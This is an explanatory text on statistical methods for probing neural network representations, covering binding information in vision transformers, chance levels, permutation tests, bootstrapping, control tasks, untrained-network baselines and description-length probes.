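They calculate H(O) by counting the possible object codes, which gives 39.9 bits for their test images. They estimate H(O | Z) with probes that predict each object in turn, given the representation and the correct labels of the objects before it. The sum of these probes' cross-entropies equals H(O | Z) plus a nonnegative penalty for inaccurate probabilities, so a weak probe makes the binding information look too small.

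Some of this information is only about features. Each image uses six colours and six shapes, so knowing the feature code rules out 28 of the 64 objects but does not show which 18 of the other 36 are present. To isolate the binding information, Huang and colleagues subtract I(F; Z), the information that the representation carries about the feature code. The feature code has an entropy of 7.0 bits, which leaves at most 32.9 bits for how the features combine.

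Accuracy can fail to reflect this distinction. Always predicting "absent" is correct for 46 of the 64 objects, or 71.9%. A second predictor, given the exact feature code, predicts "present" for all 36 possible objects and "absent" for the 28 impossible ones. It is correct for those 28 and for the 18 objects that are present, so its accuracy is also 71.9%, even though it has 7 more bits of information about the image.

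The table below shows the main results for DINOv2-Large. The first three probes receive the network's summary vector, a single vector for the whole image. The fourth receives all the patch vectors and learns which ones to use for each object.

| Probe | Error reduction | Binding information | Share of 39.9 bits | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, summary vector | 37.4% | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
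| Quadratic, summary vector | 63.0% | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep network, summary vector | 64.4% | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Attention, all patch vectors | 96.8% | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

These probes recover almost all of the binding information from the patch vectors but less than half from the summary vector. Memorisation of images can't explain this result, because the training and test images share no feature codes.

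The linear probe removes 37.4% of the errors but recovers only 14.3% of the information. The shares differ because modest gains in accuracy reduce uncertainty only slightly. For example, raising accuracy on an even-odds question from 50% to 69% removes 38% of the errors but only 0.11 of the 1 bit of uncertainty.

The linear probe's 0.8% beyond features also depends on what Huang and colleagues subtract. To treat all the summary-vector probes alike, they subtract the 5.4 bits of feature information that a quadratic probe found. A linear probe found only 2.6 bits, and subtracting that instead would leave 3.1 bits, or about 9%. Both terms are estimates that can be too low, so their difference can be too low or too high. The gap between the linear and quadratic probes is large whichever figure is subtracted.

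The measure also varies with the difficulty of the scene. In computer-generated scenes of solid objects, raising the camera so that the objects hid less of each other increased the share beyond features from 45.0% to 58.7%. On two sets of natural photographs, the share was 41.8% and 47.0%. These experiments used the summary vector together with the average of the patch vectors, so their results are not comparable with the 94.1% above.

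### Chance levels for linked answers

Some experiments count an answer as correct only if a second, related answer is correct too. If there are C equally likely labels and the two guesses are independent, the chance level is 1/C².

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) uses this kind of scoring to compare ways of passing a network's patch vectors to a probe. In the main task, an image contains one target object among 10 to 50 others. The target is a red, yellow or purple circle or triangle, so there are six possible labels. Other objects share its colour or its shape, but never both. The researchers then swap the target's colour or shape with that of another object, which changes the correct label but not the total number of each colour and shape in the image.

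The probe has to classify both the original and the edited image correctly. Two independent guesses succeed with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or 2.8%. A second task uses only black objects and asks whether the target is a circle or a triangle, so its chance level is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, or 25%. The third uses natural photographs in which two objects of the same kind but different colours, such as two animals, appear one above the other. The probe has to name the colour of each from ten options, so uniform guessing succeeds 1% of the time.

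These chance levels hold only for independent guesses. The two correct labels always differ, so a probe that predicts the same label before and after the edit scores exactly 0%. In the two-label task, a probe that starts with a random label and always switches after the edit scores 50%. A score between 25% and 50% in that task may therefore show only that the probe is sensitive to the edit, not that it can identify the shape.

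The researchers compare four inputs for the probe. The two global inputs are the network's own summary vector and the average of all patch vectors. The "foveated" input is an average of patch vectors with learned weights, so it can concentrate on a few patches. The oracle input averages only the patches on the target, which the researchers locate from the annotations. For the photographs, they also train a probe on the question alone. All results below are for one network, SigLIP.

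| Input to the probe | Target alone, colour and shape | Paired, colour and shape | Paired, shape only | Paired, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | – | – | – | 2.3% |
| Summary vector | 100.0% | 3.2% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of all patches | 100.0% | 3.5% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| Foveated | 99.6% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 17.0% |
| Oracle | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.9% | 33.0% |
| Independent guessing | 16.7% | 2.8% | 25% | 1% |

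The probe scores perfectly on the global inputs when the target is alone, but falls almost to chance on the paired colour-and-shape task. The foveated input nearly matches the oracle, so the patch vectors contain the information that the probe does not recover from the global vectors.

Single-image accuracy would have hidden much of this failure. Probes using the average of all patches scored 65.7% on single images with the fewest surrounding objects and 44.8% with the most, far above the 16.7% chance level for a single guess. If errors on the original and edited images were independent, these accuracies would give paired scores between about 20% and 43%, but the actual score was 3.5%. Michalkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the probes relied on how often colours and shapes occur in the whole scene, which the edit leaves unchanged.

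On photographs, the question-only score of 2.3% is the better baseline, because some colours are more common than others and an object's name can be a clue to its colour. The oracle's 33.0% is a more realistic ceiling than 100%, since the annotations are noisy and many objects have more than one colour. The foveated probe's 17.0% is about 48% of the way from 2.3% to 33.0%. On the ordinary error-reduction scale, which runs to 100%, it would be only 15% of the way up.

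### Testing a score against luck

Even a predictor that only guesses will sometimes score above its chance level. If it makes n independent guesses and is right with probability p on each, the probability of at least k right answers is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i guesses out of n. By convention, a result is significant if this probability is at most 5%. For 100 balanced pairs, 58 right answers have a probability of 6.7% and 59 have 4.4%, so the threshold is 59%. For 20 pairs, it is 15 right answers, or 75%.

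For *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) trained classifiers on random noise with two arbitrary labels and found accuracies of 70% or higher in small datasets. Their table of thresholds lists 58% for 100 examples and 70% for 20. A classifier has to exceed these scores, so they are one correct answer lower than the thresholds above.

The test has to set p to the right baseline. For 100 natural pairs, p is 72.6%, so a probe needs 81 right answers to score significantly above it. Zhang and colleagues' best probe on the vector that the model feeds back to itself answered about 80 of 191 questions correctly. That is more than five standard deviations above the 25% chance level but only 1.3 above the 37.2% majority-class baseline, so the result is not significant.

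The binomial formula also requires independent trials, which cross-validation does not provide because the training sets for different folds overlap. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, an article on software for analysing brain scans, therefore advises against binomial tests on cross-validated accuracies. Researchers who decode brain activity have studied this problem in detail because their experiments have the same structure as probing.

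Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, simulated brain scans that contained only noise. In a typical scanning experiment, two conditions alternate in blocks of about half a minute, so most measurements taken close together share a condition. They also look alike, because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity. When the researchers randomly assigned individual measurements to the training and test sets, average accuracy was well above the 50% expected by chance.

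Assigning whole blocks instead brought the average accuracy back to 50%, but the binomial test still failed in one common use. To get a more stable estimate, the researchers tested each block 10 times with different partners and counted every test as a new trial, even though the repeats added no new data. As a result, 16% of the pure-noise experiments came out significant, instead of the intended 5%.

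### What a permutation test may shuffle

A permutation test estimates the chance distribution from the data instead of assuming a formula for it. Researchers shuffle the labels, repeat the whole analysis, including training, and record the score. If m of k shuffles score at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is (m + 1)/(k + 1). *ADHD classification by a texture analysis of anatomical brain MRI data* uses this calculation with 100 shuffles. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

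The shuffling has to preserve any dependence between examples that would exist without the effect under study. Schreiber and Krekelberg first shuffled the labels of single measurements and again got too many false positives. In the real data, predictions for neighbouring measurements tend to be right or wrong together, so scores vary widely from one experiment to the next. Shuffling single labels breaks up these groups and makes the chance distribution too narrow. When they shuffled whole blocks of labels instead, 5% of the noise experiments were significant, as intended.

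This problem is worse for pairs of patches. Shuffling their labels one by one can even produce contradictions, such as patches A and B being on the same object, and B and C on the same object, but A and C on different objects. An alternative is to derive each image's pair labels from another image's object mask, which keeps the labels consistent and the objects realistic in size and shape. Nearby patches will still usually be labeled "same" under a borrowed mask, so the shuffled scores may be above 72.6%. A probe that scores higher than this shuffled baseline must be using more than the typical layout of objects in the frame.

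A significant result shows only that the labels and the activations are related in some way, possibly through a secondary cue. A non-significant result does not rule out a relation. *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) reports that testing a classifier's accuracy can miss differences between groups that a direct statistical test would detect. One reason is that accuracy records only whether each prediction was right, not how close the score was to the threshold.

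### Why 2,016 pairs are not 2,016 observations

Each of the 64 patches sampled from an image appears in 63 of the 2,016 pairs, so one patch with a misleading vector may make all 63 predictions wrong. All the pairs also share lighting, objects and an annotator.

Suppose a probe is 90.2% accurate on 100 images with 2,016 pairs each. Treating all 201,600 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. But if accuracy varies between images with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the average over 100 images is 8/√100 = 0.8 points, 12 times as large. Adding images would reduce this error, but sampling more patches from the same images would hardly help.

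Bootstrapping by image accounts for this. Researchers draw images at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original test set, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They keep all the patch pairs from each drawn image together, recompute the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form a confidence interval. *Objects as Addresses* uses 5,000 such resamples.

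The majority-class baseline also varies from one set of images to another. To test the margin over the baseline, researchers should therefore recompute the accuracy and the baseline in each resample and take their difference. The same method works for comparing two networks. Some images are hard for both, so using the same resampled images for each network cancels much of that shared variation.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.6 points for the foveated probe's 93.5%, over five training runs with different random seeds. This shows how much the result depends on the random elements of training, but not how much it would change with a new set of test images.

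### Splitting the data

Related examples should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. For patch pairs, this means splitting by image, as Singal does. If several images show the same scene, they all have to stay on the same side. Zhou keeps the near and far versions of each construction scene in the same fold, so a probe isn't tested on a scene it saw in training.

Splitting related examples between the training and test sets can lower the score as well as raise it. Each of Zhou's scenes appears once with each label. If the near version were in the training set and the far version in the test set, a probe that recognised the scene would tend to repeat the training label, which is wrong for the test version. This leak could push accuracy below 50%.

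Leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all examples except one and tests on that one, has a similar flaw. With 50 examples labeled "same" and 50 labeled "different", a predictor that always gives the majority label in its training data scores 0%, although its chance level is 50%. When the test example is "same", the training data contain 49 "same" and 50 "different" labels, so the predictor gives "different". When the test example is "different", it gives "same".

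The AUC of such a predictor is also 0 if it outputs the share of "same" labels in its training data. That share is 49/99 when the held-out example's label is "same" and 50/99 when it is "different", so every same-object example ranks below every different-object one. A real probe that finds little information in the activations may also output the base rate and therefore score below chance. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, a review of cross-validation in brain imaging, finds that leave-one-out gives unstable and biased estimates. Holding out equal numbers of each label, as Schreiber and Krekelberg do with their blocks, keeps the training data balanced and removes this particular bias.

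### Choosing the layer

If researchers use the same data to choose the best layer and to measure its accuracy, the reported score will be too high on average. Suppose a network has 24 layers, none of which carries the property, and each is tested on 100 balanced pairs. A single layer reaches the 59% threshold by chance 4.4% of the time. If the layers' scores were independent, the chance that at least one would reach it is 1 − 0.956²⁴, or about 66%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

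A simple remedy is to raise the threshold. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity* ran 14 tests on balanced sets of 300 trials and divided the 5% significance level by 14, which raised the number of correct answers needed from 167 to 175. This corrects the significance test, but the chosen layer's accuracy is still overestimated.

Choosing the layer on separate data solves both problems. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and *Objects as Addresses* looks for the layer and head that best separate individual objects of the same category. DINOv2-Base has 144 heads, so at least one is likely to score unusually high by luck. The researchers choose the head on 102 development images, then test it unchanged on 101 other images from the same collection and 1,414 from a different one. The attention weights of the chosen DINOv2 head reach an AUC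 of 0.795 on the images from the same collection and 0.738 on those from the different one, so lucky selection can't explain the result.

When there are too few images for a separate development set, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer again for each fold using only that fold's training data. Zhou does this for experiments that alter the model's activations. But for the main probe of whether the worker is near the excavator, Zhou chose the layer with the highest AUC and reported its score of 0.824 on the same images. All images of a scene are in the same fold, but every scene contributed to the choice of layer, so the score is probably a little too high. With 355 scenes, this is unlikely to explain much of the difference between 0.824 and the chance level of 0.5.

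A permutation test can also account for choosing the best layer if it repeats the search in every shuffle. Researchers probe all the layers with the shuffled labels and keep the highest score each time. They then compare the best score from the real labels with the distribution of these maxima.

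## Testing what the probe can learn by itself

Even when a probe beats the majority-class baseline by a significant margin, part of its score can come from what it learned from its own training labels. The two standard ways to measure that part are a control task, in which the probe learns arbitrary labels from the same network, and an untrained-network baseline, in which it learns the real labels from a network with random weights.

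### How a probe can supply what the network lacks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes* uses a toy language to illustrate the problem. Its words belong to three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but the network has learned a single category for R and S. A probe that received only the network's category for each word could not separate R from S either.

But real vectors also carry the identity of the word, so the probe can memorise from the training labels which words are R and which are S. Its accuracy will then be high on all three parts of speech, wrongly suggesting that the network makes the distinction.

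### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang measure this kind of memorisation for part-of-speech tagging on English news text, which uses 45 tags. They assign each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) one random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. They then train a new probe on the random tags, with the same design, settings and vectors as the original probe. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the new probe's held-out accuracy.

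The random tags have roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. Otherwise, part of the selectivity would come from the difference between the two tasks' majority-class baselines.

When each word type gets one random tag, memorising the tags raises the probe's held-out accuracy, which is the score that probing studies report. If every occurrence got a new random tag instead, memorising the tag for one occurrence of "dog" would not help with the next, so even the most powerful probe would score at chance on held-out data. Its ability to fit noise would show up only in its training accuracy.

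The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) describes one with no trained weights. It returns the tag that a word had in the training data, or the most common tag overall if the word did not occur there. No probe can do better, so the maximum control accuracy depends on how many held-out words also occur in the training data.

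### Similar accuracy, different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that newer networks have long replaced. So the figures below are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the method.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, reduced to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
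| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score within 0.3 points of each other on the real tags but differ by almost 29 points on the control tags. The probe with a large hidden layer scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task, so its small gain on the real task could easily come from the probe rather than from ELMo.

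The number of weights in a probe is a poor predictor of how much it memorises. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has 1,024 × 45 = 46,080 weights, not counting constants. The probe with 10 hidden units has only 10,690 weights but memorises more. The reduced linear probe also has 10,690 weights and memorises far less, so the difference between the two smaller probes comes from the nonlinear step in the hidden layer.

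Hewitt and Liang also tried other ways of restraining the probes. Using less training data worked for part-of-speech tagging, as did weight decay, which penalises large weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not reliably help. In a probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

Low selectivity means that a probe could have memorised a lot, but it doesn't show that the probe did so on the real task. In Zhang and Bowman's study, giving each word its most common real tag was right 89.9% of the time, so even near-perfect memorisation of one tag per word can't explain an accuracy of 97.3%. Low selectivity does cast doubt on comparisons between two probes or two layers that differ by a few tenths of a point.

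A second experiment is closer to object binding because it tests pairs of words. The probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the verb that a subject depends on. In the control task, each word type is randomly assigned one of three rules: it attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which like Singal's multiplies the numbers in one vector by those in the other, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, a selectivity of only 6.6 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task. Probes on pairs can therefore memorise a great deal, even without hidden layers.

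Selectivity can also change how we interpret a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer is closer to the input, so word identity may be easier to read there, which could explain its slightly higher accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* claims only that this reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

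### The untrained-network baseline

Zhang and Bowman compare trained networks with an untrained one whose weights they drew at random. The architecture, input sentences, vector size, probe and its labelled data all stay the same, so any difference in score must come from the trained weights.

The networks are LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running vector. The table compares the best trained network with the first layer of the untrained one, for parts of speech and the more detailed supertags.

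| Share of the probe's training data | Parts of speech, trained | Parts of speech, untrained | Supertags, trained | Supertags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 85.4% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 77.0% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 83.9% | 62.0% |

With all the data, the untrained network scores only three points below the trained one on parts of speech and beats the word-by-word baseline of 89.9%. With 1% of the data, it scores 20 points below the trained network and seven points below the baseline, which drops to 81.8%.

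Random features score well because random weights transform the input but preserve much of the information in it. Each vector still depends on the word and its neighbours, and different contexts give different vectors. With enough labelled examples, a probe can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to name a neighbouring word from a single vector, and the probes did better with vectors from the untrained network than with those from any trained one. Better recall of the neighbours therefore can't explain why trained networks do better on the tags.

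An untrained vision transformer would also pass on much of its input, since its patch vectors would still depend on the pixels and, if the network adds position vectors, on the location of the patch. An IsSameObject probe might learn from these vectors that nearby or similar patches often belong to the same object. The probe's score would show how well it can do with the architecture and the pixels before the network has learned anything.

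Studies differ in which weights they randomise. Zhang and Bowman randomise the whole network. Hewitt and Liang keep ELMo's trained word vectors and randomise only the layers above, so their baseline includes everything ELMo learned about words in isolation. On this baseline, a linear probe reached 96.3% and a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.1%, slightly more than the 97.0% that the hidden-layer probe reached on ELMo's second layer. The hidden-layer probe's selectivity was 1.6 on the randomised layers and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer, so it reached about the same accuracy on ELMo's layer with less help from word identity.

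Test items repeated from the training data make random features look even better. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 collections of probing data and found many such repeats. They removed the test items that exact memorisation could solve and compared how much accuracy probes lost on trained and random networks. The loss was larger on random networks in 11 of the 17 collections. In a task that divides sentences into phrases, a probe with one hidden layer lost 10% of its accuracy on BERT, a language model, and 32% on a randomised copy. In four of the six exceptions, memorisation could solve few test items. Filtering out repeats is therefore a simple way to make the baseline more informative.

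### Control accuracy depends on the representation too

The argument for control tasks assumes that no network can have learned the arbitrary labels, so control accuracy measures only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers and their own method, which trains vectors to place before the input so that the language model itself outputs the tag.

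| Method | Real, trained | Control, trained | Selectivity | Real, random | Control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the network was random, so it can't be a property of the probe alone. The two baselines also give conflicting results for prompting, which memorises the most of the three methods as measured by selectivity but, on the random network, learns almost nothing beyond the majority-class baseline of 12.6%.

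The objection is right about what control accuracy measures, but subtracting it from accuracy on the real task is still useful. A trained network may encode word identity in a form that is easy to read, and a probe can then use it on the real task as well as the control task. Because selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, researchers should measure it for every layer and network they compare, as Hewitt and Liang did, rather than once per probe.

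The direction of the effect also varies. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a control accuracy of about 76% on the randomised layers and 71% on ELMo's first layer, the reverse of the GPT-2 result. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang's baseline kept the trained word vectors, while Li, Cotterell and Sachan randomised everything.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the search for weak probes altogether. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label T and the representation R:

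I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A probe's cross-entropy can only overestimate H(T | R), so the probe can only underestimate the information R carries about T. A better probe gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers interested in information should therefore always use the best probe they can train. On this view, they argue, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property. They also question why a test should penalise memorisation, since knowing a language includes memorising its words.

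Their argument limits what a probe can show about a network, as they acknowledge. Processing can't add information about the label, so a network's vectors can't contain more of it than the original sentence does. If every sentence gets different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much, and a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about the network. Likewise, any information about objects in an image's patch vectors was already in the pixels.

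To get a usable comparison, Pimentel and colleagues replace control tasks with control functions, which strip the representation instead of changing the labels. One such function discards the context and keeps only the identity of the word. The gain is the extra information in the full representation:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

where c(R) is the stripped version. They estimate it as the difference between the cross-entropies of two probes. For English parts of speech, the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and a probe on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, left 0.39. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. Across 11 languages, BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five. For grammatical relations between words it did so in all 11, by at most 12.2%.

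Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. In Turkish, for example, BERT scored 0.13 bits worse than fastText. The probes had too little data to extract all the information in BERT's vectors, so ease of learning affected the scores of even the strongest probes available. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is sensible to study and call for a proper definition of it.

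Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They split the probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones given R. A low cross-entropy can come from an informative representation or from a probe that learned its task well, and we can't tell which from the total. They also show that control tasks and control functions have nearly the same error term if both use cross-entropy and perfect randomisation.

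Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments support this equivalence less well than they suggest. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion correlate just as weakly. All these correlations are low by ordinary standards, and choosing a probe by selectivity would often give a different probe than choosing by gain.

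### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a way to measure how easily labels can be extracted from representations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe too, so the total includes the bits needed to convey it.

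The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels with no model, which costs log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the data run out:

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σ (cost of each later block under the probe trained on all earlier blocks)

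Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice sends 800 IsSameObject labels in blocks ending at labels 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first block takes 100 bits. With network A, the probe then needs 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 bits per label in the later blocks, so the total is 100 + 50 + 80 + 120 = 350 bits. With network B, it needs 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and the total is 450 bits. The probes end up equally good, but A's representation lets the probe reach that level with fewer examples. In a real experiment, each block should consist of whole images, to keep related pairs together.

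The other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It treats each weight as uncertain and uses more bits for weights that need high precision, so training removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the labels.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives online code lengths in thousands of bits. Sending the labels without a model would take about 5,100.

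| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, selectivity is −2.6 points, but the control tags need a much longer code than the real tags. The variational code length, for example, is 163 for the real tags and 267 for the control tags. The probe can look up arbitrary tags accurately, but it needs many examples or many weights to do so. After training with the variational code, the second and third layers of the layer-0 probe kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the control tags.

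Selectivity is negative at layer 0 because word identity is enough to predict the control tags, while some real tags depend on context, which layer 0 lacks. The accuracies correctly reflect this difference between the two tasks, although Voita and Titov treat them as wrong.

Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. For parts of speech in another collection of texts, the first layer scored 97.8% in the trained network and 95.7% in one with random upper layers, while the online code lengths were 192 and 294. The separation is not always clear. On a task similar to IsSameObject, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code at the second layer was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one (54.3 against 56.8).

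Researchers still use this approach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same two codes when explaining how to implement description-length probes. However, Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that such probes are not inherently better, since ordinary probes also separate trained from random networks once repeated test items are removed. A short code shows only that something in the vectors makes the labels easy to learn. If nearness predicts IsSameObject and is easy to read from the vectors, it will shorten the code too.

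### Whether any baseline can settle the question

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) argue in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that none of these baselines can establish that a network represents grammatical structure. They propose a rival explanation, the context-only hypothesis, in which the probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words and learns the grammar on its own.

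To show that this is possible, they trained probes to predict a word's neighbours from its BERT vector. With a vocabulary of 8,282 words to choose from, probes on the best layers predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. For words three positions away, accuracy was still 14.7%, compared with about 6% for vectors without context.

Kunz and Kuhlmann then examine four baselines. Random word vectors and random labels test only memorisation. Word vectors without context lack the information about neighbouring words that the probe is hypothesised to use. The untrained network comes closest to testing this hypothesis because it has access to the same neighbouring words as a trained one, but the trained network might compress them into a more useful form without representing grammar.

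They also question weak probes and small training sets. If BERT represented grammar directly, its advantage over plain word vectors should be largest when the probe has little data. But with up to 1,024 training examples, probes for grammatical relations did better on BERT's word vectors than on its sixth layer. Vector length also affected the results. When they joined each ELMo word vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, it overtook ELMo's first layer for training sets of up to 2,048 examples. Baselines should therefore use vectors of the same length as the representation under study.

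Zhang and Bowman's results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, because their untrained network carried the identities of neighbouring words better than the trained ones and still did worse on the tags. The broader version, in which training produces a more useful summary of the context, is still consistent with them. But a summary that groups words by how they behave in sentences is close to what many researchers mean by grammatical information. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest describing representations as having features that make a task easier or harder to learn, and comparisons with baselines can support such claims.

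### Properties that are only noise

A probe can also decode a property that the network had no use for. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random place after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings, so its presence had nothing to do with the answer. A probe could still tell from a string's vector whether it contained a c, with accuracy considerably above chance.

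Smaller networks carried less of this irrelevant information. When Ravichander and colleagues varied the network's size from 10 to 600 units, the probe was less accurate on the smaller networks, while accuracy on the main task hardly changed. Larger probes did not necessarily detect more of the irrelevant information.

The same effect appeared in real text with networks trained only on past-tense sentences. The probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Most of the accuracy above the 50% baseline came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. Without them, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the baseline.

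Control tasks can't detect this problem, because the vectors do encode the letter c and the tense, so high selectivity would be the correct result. An untrained-network baseline is more useful because it would show how much of this information a probe can recover without any training of the network. It still wouldn't show whether the trained network uses what the probe finds.

### Controls for position in a chain of thought

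In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas adapt the control task to a different kind of memorisation. They save a language model's activations at every token (a word or part of a word) while it reasons step by step. They then insert the activations from one token into a second run, in which the model has to answer the same question immediately. They label those activations "recovering" if the answer is right and "failed" if it is wrong. A linear probe has to predict the label from the activations alone.

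Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by detecting a token's position in the reasoning and predicting the usual success rate at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas use two controls to test for this.

The origin control gives each position in the chain one random label for all questions and keeps the overall share of recovering labels. It is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words. A probe can solve it only by recognising the position and memorising its label. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among all the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its exact success rate, so position is the only information that can still help a probe. This control serves only as a baseline to subtract and, unlike a permutation test, yields no p-value.

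The table shows averages over 25 reasoning tasks. The scores are AUCs, so selectivity here is a difference between two AUCs.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The origin control rules out memorised positions as the whole explanation. The within-position control rules out the success rate at each position, which raises a probe's score only 0.03 to 0.05 above the chance level of 0.5. Within-position selectivity was positive for every task in both models. The weakest result was on a task about judging causes, where the Qwen probe reached an AUC of only 0.524. Its selectivity there was 0.042 within positions and −0.021 against the origin control.

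Neither control rules out that the probe relies on differences between questions. Some questions may be easy enough that activations from almost anywhere in the chain recover the answer. A probe that detected easy questions would do well on the real labels but not on the shuffled ones, because shuffling also breaks the link between questions and labels. The means of 0.284 and 0.263 may therefore partly reflect this effect. Computing the AUC within each question would remove it, just as computing it within each image removes differences between images.

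### A control task for pairs of patches

Applying the method to IsSameObject requires replacing the word type with a property that recurs in new images and that the patch vectors encode. Location is the simplest choice.

A researcher could build a control for the study of vision transformers by Li and colleagues by dividing its 37 by 37 grid of patches into 36 regions, six across and six down. Most regions would be six patches wide and six high, and those along two edges would have an extra row or column. This gives 666 pairs of regions, including 36 that pair a region with itself. The researcher would give each pair an arbitrary label, "same" or "different", and keep these labels for every image. Any two patches would take the label of their pair of regions. The researcher would then train the usual probe on the usual training images and score it on the held-out ones.

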